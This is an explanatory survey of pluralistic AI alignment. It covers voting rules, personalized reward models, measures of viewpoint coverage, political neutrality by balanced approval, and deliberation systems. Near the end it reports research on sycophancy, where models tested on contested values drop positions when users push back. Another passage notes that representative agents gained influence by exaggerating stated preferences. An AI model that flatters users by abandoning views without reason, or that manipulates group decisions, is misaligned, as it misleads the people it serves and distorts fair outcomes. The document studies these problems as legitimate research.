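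A maximal lottery mixes answers when majority preferences form a cycle. Suppose 40 percent of people rank three answers X, Y, Z, 35 percent rank them Y, Z, X, and 25 percent rank them Z, X, Y. X beats Y by 30 percentage points, Y beats Z by 50, and Z beats X by 20. The maximal lottery gives X 50 percent of the time, Y 20 percent and Z 30 percent. More people rank Y first than Z, yet Y appears less often, because the lottery balances the margins of victory and does not represent groups in proportion to their size.

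Nash learning therefore does not protect a persistent minority. Its advantages are that it handles cyclic preferences, is unaffected by exact duplicates of an answer, and has the worst-case guarantee for mean value described earlier.

Brodkey and colleagues extended this guarantee to groups. When the groups do not overlap, a developer can run Nash learning separately for each. But one user may be a student, a parent and someone who asks for brief answers. Ten such groups can overlap in 1,024 combinations, most with very little data. The method keeps a mixture of answers for each group, combines the mixtures for all the groups a user belongs to, and updates them from that user's single comparison. It guarantees that no fixed policy would be much more popular within any group than the method's answers.

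The amount of data needed depends mainly on the size of the smallest group. If that group were a tenth as large, training would need about ten times as many comparisons from the whole population. Adding more groups requires little extra data. In the case of A and B, users would get their favorite answers if their account settings showed which group they were in, but everyone would get A if the settings didn't distinguish the groups. A minority the developer did not think to name would also have no guarantee of its own.

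### Personal rewards from shared components

Training a separate reward model for each person would take far more data than most people supply, so researchers build each person's reward from a few shared components. The reward is a weighted sum of the components' scores, as in the kidney example, except that the components are learned during training instead of named by a researcher.

Low-rank methods such as LoRe (2025) learn shared preference components from all users, then estimate only a short list of weights on those components for each new user. Variational preference learning (2024) uses a neural network to convert a few of a user's choices into a distribution over possible preferences, which shows how uncertain the estimate is.

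*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) combines these ideas in Variational Reward Factorization. A neural network converts each of the user's choices into an estimated position on a map of preferences and a variance. The method then averages the positions, giving more weight to those with less variance. If one choice suggests −1 with a variance of 1 and another suggests +0.5 with a variance of 4, the combined estimate is −0.7.

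The shared components also have positions and variances on this map, and the weight each component gets for a user depends on how close the two are. When the components disagree about a pair of answers, the predicted chance that the user prefers the higher-scoring one moves closer to 50 percent. A two-point lead normally means an 88 percent chance, but this drops to 78 percent if the weighted variance of the components' estimates of that lead is 4.

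#### How much personalization helps

Lee and colleagues measured how often each method correctly predicted which of two answers a person would prefer. The table shows results on three datasets. PersonalLLM simulates users with very diverse tastes, TL;DR contains people's comparisons of summaries, and PRISM contains the conversations described earlier.

| Method | PersonalLLM | TL;DR | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
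| One reward model for everybody | 90.4% | 60.9% | 60.1% |
| Variational preference learning | 86.6% | 57.7% | 59.2% |
| LoRe | 89.0% | 61.7% | 60.0% |
| Variational Reward Factorization | 95.3% | 62.9% | 61.8% |

The new method gained five points with simulated users but only about two with real ones. The older methods did no better than a single reward model on PRISM, where users had fewer than six conversations on average. New users are a particular problem. On PersonalLLM, one low-rank method predicted 94.4 percent of choices by users in its training data but only 81.1 percent by new users. A single reward model scored 90.5 percent.

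These averages do not show how people with unusual preferences fared, and the design of such methods gives some reason for concern. Training chooses the components that best explain everyone's choices, so a preference that only 1 percent of people hold may not get its own component. Many methods, including Lee and colleagues', also don't allow negative weights. If Clara dislikes frankness, the model could give her a weight of zero on a component that rewards it, but could represent her dislike only if another component rewarded gentleness.

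A clearer benefit of the new method is fewer overconfident predictions. On PRISM, the average gap between its predicted probabilities and people's choices was 68 percent smaller than for a single reward model. An assistant with a realistic measure of its uncertainty could ask a question or offer two answers instead of guessing.

Wrong guesses can cancel out the advantage of personalization. In the 80/20 population, shrinkage with one noisy observation per person gave the wrong sign to 72 percent of the minority and about 2 percent of the majority. With those error rates, a personalized assistant choosing between A and B would achieve a mean value of 0.85, below the 0.92 from giving everyone B. With three observations per person, the minority's error rate falls to 31 percent and the mean value rises to 0.94. The answer acceptable to both groups is therefore the better starting point for new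 users.

#### Narrowing what people see

An assistant that perfectly learns a person's preferences may still serve them badly. If Clara prefers gentle answers and always gets them, she may never hear that her business plan has a fatal flaw. Halpern and colleagues warn in their survey that personalization can narrow the information people receive and reinforce their existing views, and they cite proposals to limit it.

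Halpern and colleagues deliberately kept the ensemble of reward models small in their calibration method, partly to avoid tailoring answers too closely to each user. People can then choose among a few broad perspectives, each shared by many others. This suits a sizable minority, but someone with a rare combination of values has to settle for the nearest option.

### Personal reward models as a jury

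Personalization cannot settle decisions that apply to everyone, such as an online community's moderation policy or an organ exchange's priorities. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, proposes using personal reward models to make such decisions by voting. A language model writes a varied list of possible answers, each personal reward model ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner. Because estimating preferences is separate from combining them, anyone can inspect the ballots or change the voting rule without retraining the reward models.

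With only two answers, all the voting rules that Freedman tested amount to a majority vote, so a representative jury picks A. Voting also discards anything the personal reward models may have learned about how strongly jurors prefer an answer. Doubling all of a juror's weights would leave their ranking, and therefore their vote, unchanged. Members of the 20 percent minority would outnumber the others in about 10 percent of random three-person juries but almost never in a jury of 30, because larger juries represent the population more accurately.

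When there are more answers to choose from, the voting rule matters. Freedman simulated people from the sixteenth, twentieth and twenty-first centuries by giving them different weights on six moral concerns, such as care, equality and respect for authority. Personal reward models fitted to their choices ranked 86 to 91 percent of new pairs of answers correctly. Juries of 30 then chose among answers to questions about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft.

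When all jurors came from the same century, four voting rules picked the same winner in seven of nine cases. When the jury mixed the centuries, the rules agreed on only one of three questions. On marriage, two rules picked the sixteenth-century juries' answer and two picked the twentieth-century juries' answer. Freedman set the weights by hand, so the experiment is not evidence about what people in those centuries valued. It does illustrate that the choice of voting rule matters most when jurors disagree most.

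Freedman mainly aims to keep an AI system from preserving the values of the period in which its developers trained it. The developer regularly recruits new jurors, estimates their weights on the existing components, and removes the jurors recruited earliest. If the population's values shift by at most δ per period and the jury includes people from the last five periods, keeping the earlier recruits adds at most 2δ to the distance between the jury's values and the population's. Including fewer periods would reduce this error but leave fewer jurors, and small groups would lose their seats first. In a random jury of 30, a group that makes up 1 percent of the population has no juror 74 percent of the time.

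Keeping the components fixed makes these updates easy, but the jury's votes can't reflect a new concern that none of the original components measures. If people start to care about the welfare of farmed fish, for example, new jurors who share that concern will vote as if they did not.

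## Can a single answer or rule be fair to people who disagree?

A single answer has to serve people who disagree when a policy must apply to everyone or when an assistant has no information about the person asking. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three ways for a model to be pluralistic, only one of which requires a single answer to accommodate everybody.

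### Three kinds of pluralism

The definitions start by distinguishing correct answers from reasonable ones. An answer is correct if someone can conclusively verify it, or if the overwhelming majority of people from all backgrounds would agree with it. It is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths of the population" would agree with it. The set of all reasonable answers to a question is its Overton window, a term from political science for the range of policies the public considers acceptable.

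A model has Overton pluralism if its output contains every answer in the Overton window, either as separate answers or combined in one reply. It has steerable pluralism with respect to a list of attributes, such as cultures or schools of thought, if its answer faithfully reflects whichever listed attribute it is given. It has distributional pluralism with respect to a population if it is as likely to give each answer as that population is.

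Suppose people ask an assistant whether their city should ban cars from its center. Sixty percent of residents want a ban, 30 percent want no ban, and 10 percent want one only on weekends.

| Kind of pluralism | What the assistant does | Who reads the 10 percent's view |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | Presents all three positions in one reply | Everyone |
| Steerable | Argues from the perspective the user names, such as that of a worried shop owner | Users who ask for it |
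| Distributional | Argues for a ban in 60 percent of conversations, against it in 30 percent, and for a weekend ban in 10 percent | One user in ten, who reads nothing else |

Each kind of pluralism depends on a choice that can exclude a minority. For Overton pluralism, someone must decide how much support makes a view reasonable, and a 15 percent threshold would exclude the weekend ban. Steerable pluralism requires a list of permitted attributes, and Sorensen and colleagues warn that broad attributes can reduce people to stereotypes. Distributional pluralism requires a target population, which is hard to identify for a general-purpose assistant.

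#### What post-training does to the range

Post-training, the stage that includes RLHF, can make a model worse at the second and third kinds. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) gave models examples from one source, such as a person's earlier survey answers, and had them predict the next one. They compared three pretrained models with the versions their developers had post-trained to follow instructions. The post-trained versions were significantly less accurate in 35 of 76 comparisons and more accurate in only seven. On ordinary tests of knowledge and skill, they were less accurate in two of 24 and more accurate in eight.

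Accuracy understates the loss, because the post-trained models were also far too confident. When Google's Gemma 3 predicted individuals' answers to the World Values Survey, post-training lowered its accuracy only from 42.1 to 40.4 percent. But the typical probability the model gave to a person's actual answer (the geometric mean) fell from about 22 percent to under 2 percent. A model this confident in the usual answer gives almost no probability to the answers of people who differ.

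Spectrum Tuning is an alternative post-training method that uses data from more than 40 sources, many of which are sets of answers from one person. It raised the typical probability to about 26 percent and accuracy to 42.6 percent. In 15 comparisons on multiple-choice tasks the models had not trained on, it gave better probabilities than the pretrained model in 14 but better accuracy in only three. Its main benefit was therefore more realistic uncertainty, with little improvement in identifying what a particular person thinks.

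*From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* finds that aligned models give longer answers, which cover what the original model would have spread over several. Some of the variety lost between answers therefore reappears within individual answers, a shift from distributional to Overton pluralism.

### How much of the range does one answer cover?

*Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measured coverage by asking 1,208 Americans whether they felt represented. The study used 60 questions on politics, religion, work and family. Each participant wrote a short opinion on three of the questions, rated how well eight models' answers represented it, and voted on other participants' opinions. The researchers then grouped people who had voted alike and treated each group as holding one viewpoint.

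A model covers a viewpoint if the people who hold it rate its answer at least 4 out of 5 on average. The score for a question is

coverage = viewpoints covered / all viewpoints found

One question about gun control produced six viewpoints. An answer that represented only two of them, the 61 percent who wanted stricter laws and the 5 percent with a mixed position, would score 2/6, or 0.33. A second version of the score, which weights each viewpoint by its number of supporters, would give that answer 0.66. The unweighted version is the better test of whether minorities are included, because it counts a view held by 5 percent of people as much as the majority's.

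The eight models, all from 2025 or earlier, averaged 0.39, with little difference between the best and the worst. Counting a viewpoint as covered if any of the eight covered it would raise the score to only 0.69. On the weighted score, the models averaged 0.48, while answers that satisfied only the largest group on every question would have scored 0.52. The largest group often felt poorly represented too, so the low scores do not mean that models served majorities at the expense of minorities.

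The scores are least reliable for small minorities. About 60 people judged each question, and they fell into seven or eight groups on average. A viewpoint held by 5 percent would have about three supporters in the study, and if one of them changed a rating, that could change whether the viewpoint counted as covered.

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, adds that coverage depends on who proposed the viewpoints and who judged them defensible. It also recommends checking automated judges against people, especially on views unfamiliar to the judge. Poole-Dayan and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro predict participants' ratings on the political questions. Its scores mostly matched theirs, but would have moved Claude 3.7 Sonnet from seventh place to second.

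An answer can also mention every topic and still leave out some views on those topics. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) compared book reviews written by people with reviews written by models playing different personas. Gemini 2.5's reviews included 98 percent of the topics that human reviewers raised, but all the models covered considerably fewer of the reviewers' perspectives. In the car-ban example, an answer might discuss shops, noise and air quality without mentioning the case for a weekend ban.

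Developers can train for coverage directly, and *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) does this with a single small model. But higher coverage does not guarantee that people on each side will accept the answer. Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared their results with an earlier study in which people judged models' political slant. Models with higher coverage tended to seem more slanted, but the correlation was moderate and included only seven models, so the evidence is weak. Adding one group's view may also put off another group.

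### Approval from every side

*A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) proposes judging an answer by whether people on each side of a dispute say it fairly includes their perspective. Under its standard, called maximum equal approval, the percentage who say so should be the same on each side and as high as possible.

Stray rejects a simpler standard, that an AI system should never change anyone's political opinions, because people sometimes have good reasons to change their minds. A developer could train a model to meet this standard, but the model would have to withhold those reasons or argue against them. Equal approval permits persuasion as long as both sides consider the answer fair.

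*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) turns the idea into a two-step rule. The first step discards any answer if another one would raise one side's approval without lowering the other's. The second picks the remaining answer with the smallest gap in approval between the sides. Without the first step, a refusal that everybody dislikes equally would count as perfectly neutral.

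Maximum equal approval does not depend on how large the sides are. Suppose the majority makes up 80 percent of people. One answer has the approval of 90 percent of the majority but only 30 percent of the minority, and another has the approval of 70 percent of each side. The first has more supporters overall, 78 percent against 70, but the rule selects the second. Stray and colleagues note that developers could instead make approval proportional to each side's size.

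#### A test on twenty disputes

To test the rule, Stray and colleagues collected 200 prompts from Reddit on 20 American controversies, including abortion, gun control and immigration. Some prompts were neutral and others were heavily charged. Each prompt received eight answers: five models' default answers, one written from each side's perspective, and a balanced one with a short paragraph for each side. The 7,434 participants each stated their position on four issues and rated one answer per issue, without knowing which model had written it. The approval score converts "strongly disagree" to 0, "neutral" to 0.5 and "strongly agree" to 1.

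| Answer | Approval from the more conservative side | Approval from the more liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Written from the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Written from the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Claude default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Grok default | 0.60 | 0.61 |

Each side's approval of the balanced answer was about 0.06 lower than its approval of an answer that favored it. The balanced answer came closest to maximum equal approval on 60 percent of the issues. Approval of Grok's default answer was nearly as even between the two sides, but both liked it less than the balanced answer, which is why the rule needs its first step.

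Every issue had at least one answer that scored above 0.60 with both sides. A score of 0.60 is mild approval, closer to "neutral" than to "agree", which counts as 0.75. On some issues, people objected to any mention of the other side, which the averages don't show. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26 percent lower for the balanced answer than for the one that took their side. A participant who disliked a balanced answer about school vouchers wrote that there were not two sides to consider.

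#### Group-aware consensus

Polis, an open-source tool for large online consultations, applies a related rule to statements written by the participants themselves. People submit short statements and vote to agree, disagree or pass on those of others. The software then sorts the voters into groups according to their votes. To find statements with support across the groups, it calculates a group-aware consensus score:

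score = product over all groups of (agree votes in the group + 1) / (all votes in the group + 2)

Because the formula multiplies the groups' shares, strong support in one group cannot make up for near-total rejection in another. In the following example, all 80 members of group A and all 20 members of group B vote on two statements.

| Statement | Group A agrees | Group B agrees | Total support | Group-aware consensus |
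|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Ban cars from the center" | 76 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 80% | 77/82 × 5/22 = 0.21 |
| "Ban cars at weekends" | 56 of 80 | 14 of 20 | 70% | 57/82 × 15/22 = 0.47 |

The weekend ban wins with less total support, but the formula doesn't require equal support across groups. A statement with 90 percent support in one large group and 50 percent in another would score 0.45, slightly more than one with 66 percent in both. A rule based on maximum equal approval would select the second statement.

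The added 1 and 2 shrink each group's estimated agreement rate toward 50 percent, so the formula again combines estimation with aggregation. If all 80 members of group A reject a statement, its score is multiplied by 1/82, or about 0.01. If a group has only three voters and all of them reject it, the factor is 1/5. This prevents three hasty votes from pushing a statement's score close to zero, but it also gives a minority with few participants a weaker veto.

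### From public votes to a trained model

Collective Constitutional AI was an early attempt to train a language model on the results of such a process. In 2023, the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, invited about 1,000 Americans to write and vote on rules for an AI system's behavior. The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on Polis.

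The researchers used group-aware consensus to select statements, merged similar ones and rewrote them as a constitution, a list of principles a model uses during training to judge its own answers. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues reported in 2024 that about half of the public's constitution overlapped in substance with the one Anthropic's staff wrote. They trained one small model on each. The model trained on the public constitution showed less social bias on a standard test covering nine categories, such as age and disability. The two models performed about equally well in language and mathematics.

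This process protects a minority from principles it rejects, if the software recognizes it as a group. But the minority cannot add a principle that only its members want, because the other group's low support would reduce the principle's score. The model trained on the resulting constitution also has a single set of principles for everyone. In the 80/20 population, neither "be frank" nor "be gentle" would be likely to pass, so the developer's default would determine how frank the assistant is.

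### Group statements drafted by a machine

Polis can select only from statements that people have already written, while the Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented in 2024, writes new ones. It is named after Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher who argued that public decisions should follow the better argument instead of power.

About five people each write an opinion on a question, such as whether the voting age should be lower. A language model then drafts several possible group statements. A second model predicts how each participant would rank them, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings to select a winner. The participants read the winning statement and write critiques, which the system uses to draft and select a revised version. In a series of experiments with more than 5,000 people, participants preferred the system's statements to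 those of human mediators 56 percent of the time, and the groups were less divided afterward.

The voting rule, the Schulze method, chooses any statement that beats every other by majority, so three people can outvote two at this stage. The minority's influence comes mainly through the critiques. The researchers analyzed the texts and found that the revised statements gave minority members' critiques more weight than the minority's share of the group. So a majority's preferred draft can still change to reflect the objections of the people it left out. But the extra weight was a tendency of the trained system, and no rule guarantees it.

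Better drafting cannot always make a single statement fair to people who disagree. Generative social choice, a method from 2024, uses a language model to produce a short list of statements that represents participants' views in proportion to how many people hold them. This works for a report on public opinion, but a group that must adopt one policy still has to choose between those views.

### Agents that represent individuals

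The Habermas Machine needs people present whenever there is something to write or criticize. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) tested a process in which AI agents do most of this work. An agent interviews a person about a topic, then joins a written discussion with four other agents. Each agent sends one message per round, and a separate AI system rewrites the group's policy as the discussion goes on.

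#### Agreement that comes too easily

The first tests used simulated people and had the agents draft rules for large teams of AI agents. All 1,000 discussions ended at the earliest possible round because everyone already agreed. The simulated people were easily satisfied with general statements.

This supports the objection that consensus methods produce bland compromises. A statement such as "The city should balance access and clean air" may satisfy both supporters and opponents of a car ban because it leaves the ban undecided. Anthis and colleagues therefore had the agents divide a budget among four priorities, such as limits on government surveillance and personal ownership of data, so that one priority could gain only if another lost.

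The ease of agreement may also come from the agents themselves. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) had agents repeat discussions that human groups had held. In the 45 groups where every person had spoken, 51 percent of the human discussions ended in full agreement, compared with 85 percent for agents based on an ordinary chat model and 96 percent for agents based on a reasoning model. The task tested reasoning, so the numbers may differ for disputes about values, but the result is a reason not to treat agreement among agents as agreement among the people they represent.

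Simulated deliberation can be unrealistic even when it starts from real people's views. In 2017, a panel of South Korean citizens discussed whether to resume construction of two nuclear reactors. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) built 498 agents from the panel's survey records. The agents reproduced neither the panel's initial opinions nor how those opinions later changed. Letting the agents debate did not consistently bring them closer to the real panel than having each one reason alone.

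#### Who gains influence

Anthis and colleagues ran 5,947 budget discussions with simulated people to find out what gives an agent influence. They measured how similar the group's final budget was to the one that the represented person wanted:

similarity = 100 − half the sum of the differences between the two budgets

If a person wants to divide the money 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent and the group divides it equally, the differences are 15, 5, 5 and 15, and the similarity is 80.

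People had more influence when they told their agent to write longer messages, to cooperate less or to state its preferences in numbers. Exaggerating the numbers also helped, but less than stating them honestly. Agents that spoke later or were based on Claude Opus 5 gained influence, while those based on Mistral Large lost some. Instructions to argue more analytically made no significant difference.

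These effects are a fairness problem because none of them depends on how many people hold a view or how much they care about it. A minority whose members do not know which instructions work, or can afford only a weaker model, would lose influence even if the formal rules stayed the same. If everybody gave the same instructions, the advantage might disappear, but the discussions would become longer and less cooperative. Anthis and colleagues suggest giving each agent a fixed speaking budget, but they have not tested this.

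#### What 746 participants thought

In the main experiment, 746 Americans each took part in three processes, in random order and on different topics. In one, they joined a discussion with four AI agents. In another, an agent interviewed them and spoke for them. In the third, a single AI system interviewed them and wrote the policy alone. When they compared the processes at the end, they rated direct participation 7.6 out of 10 on average, representation by an agent 6.9, and the single system 6.1.

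Anthis and colleagues report that representation by an agent closed 68 percent of the gap in satisfaction between the single system and direct participation, and 82 percent of the gap in perceived fairness. The satisfaction figure comes from a questionnaire after each process. The same calculation gives 58 percent for the final comparison and 40 percent for ratings during the discussions, so the measured benefit depends considerably on when and how participants are asked.

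The ratings also provide little evidence about fairness between people who disagree, because each discussion had only one human participant. The other four agents represented simulated people, so nobody had to accept a result that a real opponent had won. Opinions split evenly on how agents would compare with a discussion among humans.

Most participants felt that their agent had represented them accurately, though one wrote that theirs had been "steamrolled". People whose agents were less cooperative were more favorable toward being represented by an agent. Less cooperative agents also had more influence in the simulations, so a company competing for users would have a reason to offer assertive ones. Eighty percent of participants were moderately or extremely worried about manipulation.

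### False balance and disputed facts

Rules that reward approval can favor inaccurate answers when people disagree about facts. Suppose that 90 percent of one side and 30 percent of the other approve of an accurate answer about vaccine safety, while 55 percent of each side approve of an answer that wrongly describes the evidence as evenly divided. Neither answer has higher approval on both sides, so maximum equal approval would pick the inaccurate one.

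Sorensen and colleagues' definitions partly avoid this, because an answer that someone can conclusively refute does not become reasonable just because a debate includes it. But their second test for a reasonable answer is whether a significant part of the population agrees with it, which could still admit a popular error unless the developer also checks the evidence. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support or certainty each view has.

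Stray and colleagues studied only disputes about values. For example, they asked whether people favored carbon taxes, but not whether the climate is changing. They hypothesize that an answer that needs opponents' approval will tend to be factual, because each side will look for errors that favor the other. Their study did not test this, and requiring approval from both sides seems least likely to keep answers factual when both share a misconception or one rejects the relevant evidence.

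Presenting only one answer can be equally misleading. *Do LLMs Acknowledge Disputed Facts?* tested four models on 1,139 factual claims that the database Wikidata records as disputed. None of the models reliably mentioned the dispute, and letting them reason at length hurt more than it helped. Some of these questions have several legitimate answers, depending on which authorities a person recognizes. An assistant therefore needs to judge the state of the evidence before it decides how many sides to present, and it cannot judge that by counting approving users.

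### Who draws the groups?

Every rule that protects groups depends on which groups it recognizes. If Polis treated all 100 voters in the earlier example as one group, the full car ban would score 81/102, or 0.79, and the weekend ban 71/102, or 0.70. The majority's choice would win again, even with the same votes.

A small minority inside a larger group faces the same problem. Suppose five of group A's 80 members use wheelchairs and reject a statement that the other 75 accept. As members of group A, they reduce the statement's score by about 6 percent compared with unanimous support, but as a separate group they would reduce it by 83 percent. Software that groups people by their votes will separate these five only if they vote differently from the rest on enough statements. People who share most of the majority's views but have one serious objection are therefore easy to miss.

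Dividing groups further can also give some people too much power. If the software splits a united minority into two groups, the formula multiplies by that minority's low support twice. The number of groups affects the result much as it does when developers train for the worst-off group.

Stray and colleagues divide people into sides separately for each issue by asking where they stand on it. This is better than assuming that everyone is either liberal or conservative, because positions on issues such as labor unions and the death penalty had little to do with that division. But two sides per issue still leave out anyone who rejects the way the question is framed. Someone who wants cars banned only at weekends might have to join the supporters or opponents of a ban, and an answer that satisfied most people on both sides could ignore that position. The definition allows more than two sides,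 but the study used only two.

The choice of whose feedback to collect comes before any rule for combining it, and determines who can belong to a group. In *Who is the public?*, a report on a workshop about public feedback, Dai (2026) distinguishes an AI system's users from paid study participants and from anyone who chooses to report a problem. These populations can disagree sharply. One workshop speaker presented polls in which AI experts and Claude users were generally positive about AI, while a representative sample of Americans was generally negative. A rule that balances opposing views among users could therefore fail to reflect the opposing views in the country as a whole.

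### When the user pushes back

All of these rules assess an answer or a policy, but people talk with an assistant and can object to what it says. In *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026) argue that a model can seem pluralistic across all its users and still hide disagreement from each of them because of sycophancy, a learned tendency to agree with whoever is asking.

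In the car-ban example, suppose every resident begins by stating an opinion and the assistant agrees. It will support a ban in 60 percent of conversations, oppose it in 30 percent and recommend a weekend ban in 10 percent. These are the proportions that distributional pluralism requires, but each resident reads only their own view, and the assistant never presents the minority's reasons to the majority.

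Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, found evidence of this effect. They split Reddit comments into separate claims and checked how many of them a model's answer covered. Coverage fell when the prompt revealed the user's beliefs. The dataset of about 1,200 discussion threads is large, but Reddit's users are not representative, and Mundada and colleagues acknowledge that the results are specific to the platform.

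Vishwarupe and colleagues propose three habits for keeping disagreement visible. The assistant should say when a view is one of several reasonable ones, and point out when the user's view conflicts with others. It should also change its position only for a reason, such as new evidence or a value it had overlooked, and not because the user repeats a claim or gets annoyed. They call this last habit repair. If a resident replies "You're wrong, nobody wants a weekend ban", a sycophantic assistant would drop the option. An assistant with these habits would keep it and mention the residents who support it, but would reconsider if the user showed that the city had no legal power to impose a ban.

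Vishwarupe and colleagues tested two models with prompts about contested values, using 198 trials with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 100 with GPT-4o. Both models often moved toward the user's position, and their revisions scored poorly on whether they gave principled reasons. The test was small, and newer models have since replaced both. The scoring also requires someone to decide which reasons count as principled, and the researchers acknowledge that this judgment is itself contested. A religious user and a secular evaluator may disagree about whether an appeal to scripture is new evidence or mere insistence.

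Ratings of a first answer cannot reveal this problem. In Stray and colleagues' study, each person judged one reply to a prompt someone else had written. A balanced answer could earn equal approval there, yet the assistant could still drop one of its two paragraphs as soon as a user objected to that paragraph. To test for this, people from each side would need to rate the assistant's second reply, after a user from the other side had pushed back.

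## Which minority views should an assistant respect, and in what way?

A view can deserve one kind of respect without deserving others. If a user dismisses the weekend ban and the assistant still includes it in its answer, the assistant respects the ban's supporters by describing their view fairly. That doesn't help them campaign for the ban, give them a say in the city's decision or exempt them from the result.

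### Four meanings and four cases

Describing a view fairly means stating it accurately, with its best reasons, in words its holders would accept. Serving people on their own terms means taking their values as given when helping with their own affairs. A view has weight in shared rules if it influences decisions that apply to everyone. Protection goes further by preventing any majority, however large, from making certain decisions.

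The table gives a plausible set of answers for each of four people. A Jain user eats no meat, eggs or root vegetables for religious reasons. A doctor opposes assisted dying in a country where most people support it. A father believes that vaccines cause autism, which is false. A man wants to find his former partner and frighten her.

| View | Describe it fairly? | Serve its holder on their own terms? | Give it weight in shared rules? | Protect its holder from the majority? |
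|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religious diet | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, with a suitable meal |
| Opposition to assisted dying | Yes | Yes | Yes, one vote like anyone else's | From having to take part, but not from the law itself |
| False belief about vaccines | Yes, along with the evidence | Yes as to his child's health, but without confirming the belief | He has a vote, but his belief is not evidence | From punishment for his opinion, but not from correction |
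| Wish to frighten a former partner | Yes, for example to a psychologist | No | No | No, because she is the one who needs protection |

Whether and how an assistant should respect a minority view depends mainly on what the view requires of other people and whether it is true, and hardly at all on how many people hold it. For example, helping a man frighten his former partner would be no better if most men wanted to do the same.

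Diet is the easiest case because planning one person's dinner doesn't affect anyone else. Conflict arises only when people share a kitchen. Suppose 95 residents of a nursing home slightly prefer onion soup to the alternative, and five Jain residents cannot eat it. A majority vote would put onion soup on the menu every day. A rule that added up how much everyone cared would change the menu only if each Jain resident had more than 19 times as much at stake as each of the others. A guaranteed second dish would protect the five regardless of that ratio.

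*The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a talk about AI alignment, offers a reason for treating the five residents differently, based on the philosopher John Broome's theory that fairness requires respecting people's claims in proportion to their strength. A religious duty plausibly gives someone a stronger claim to a suitable meal than a mild liking for onions does. When only one of two people can have something, a weighted lottery could apply this theory, for example by giving a claim three times as strong as the other a 75 percent chance. But the theory needs a separate account of what counts as a claim, because the man who wants to frighten his former partner has no claim to help, however intensely he may care.

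Assisted dying is a harder case because both sides want a rule for everybody. An assistant can help a doctor write an article against a law that allows it without agreeing with her. Exempting doctors who object would let her follow her conscience and leave patients free to find another doctor. But if everyone who shares her view had a veto, a minority would be deciding for the patients.

The assistant can explain fairly to the father why people believe in the link, including the 1998 study that spread the idea, which the journal later retracted. Mocking him or assuming he doesn't care about his child would be disrespectful. Confirming the belief would also serve him badly, because he wants a healthy child.

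### Principles that people with different values could accept

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, argues that alignment does not require finding the true moral theory. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People hold different moral beliefs, and no method for settling these differences commands general agreement.
2. An AI system built on one group's moral beliefs would impose them on everybody else.
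3. People should not have to live under principles that they could accept only by giving up their own values.
4. Developers should therefore look for fair principles that people can endorse despite their moral differences.

Gabriel considers three ways to find such principles. One is to look for an overlapping consensus, in which people support the same principle, such as a human right, for different reasons. Another is to ask what people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing who they would be in society. The third is social choice, which combines the views that people actually hold.

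The veil of ignorance works well for two of the cases. People who didn't know whether they would be Jain would want a kitchen to provide a suitable dish, since this would inconvenience the others little. People who didn't know whether they would be the man or his former partner would not want an assistant to help him find her. The veil is less helpful for assisted dying, because opponents' belief that it is wrong doesn't depend on their own place in society. Still, both sides might accept an exemption for doctors, since either could one day be the minority.

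Gabriel (2025), in *A Matter of Principle?*, a talk on joint work with Geoffrey Keeling, develops the idea into the view that AI should be aligned with the principles that fair processes produce. Gabriel and Keeling reject two common alternatives, following human intentions and being "helpful, honest and harmless", which they consider incomplete because neither gives enough guidance when an AI system affects several parties. An assistant that simply followed its user's intentions would help the man find his former partner. Requiring it to be harmless would prevent that, but wouldn't settle whether an article against assisted dying is harmful. Gabriel and Keeling also argue that neither alternative is justified in the right way, because the justification would have to address the people the system affects.

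In an essay on justice and AI, Gabriel argues that some uses of AI must support citizens' rights and pay particular attention to the worst-off. This gives the minority more than a fair hearing, which matters because even a process everyone had agreed to could leave some people badly off.

One objection to the third premise is that almost any principle will be unacceptable to someone. The man who wants to frighten his former partner, for example, would reject a ban on helping him. Defenders of the argument can reply that only reasonable objections count, but then they need a standard for reasonableness, and whether a minority's objection counts may depend on that standard.

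In a blog post, Bashir raises a cultural objection to Gabriel's framework, which starts from liberal-democratic categories. People whose tradition sees technology as a way of bringing the cosmic and moral orders into harmony might not ask whose values a machine should follow, because their idea of technology would already include a moral purpose. Bashir thinks the framework feels natural for a society like his own, so his objection is weaker against using the framework in liberal democracies than against any claim that everyone in the world could endorse it on their own terms.

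### Standards for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues proposed in 2025 that developers stop treating alignment as matching preferences and instead give each AI system standards suited to its social role, negotiated by everyone with a stake in how it behaves. They argue that preferences represent values poorly. A Jain user avoids potatoes out of duty, and a large negative weight on potatoes doesn't distinguish that duty from a strong dislike. They also observe that people who disagree about values often agree about roles. Customers with different religions and politics can all expect a pharmacist to give correct doses and keep their prescriptions private.

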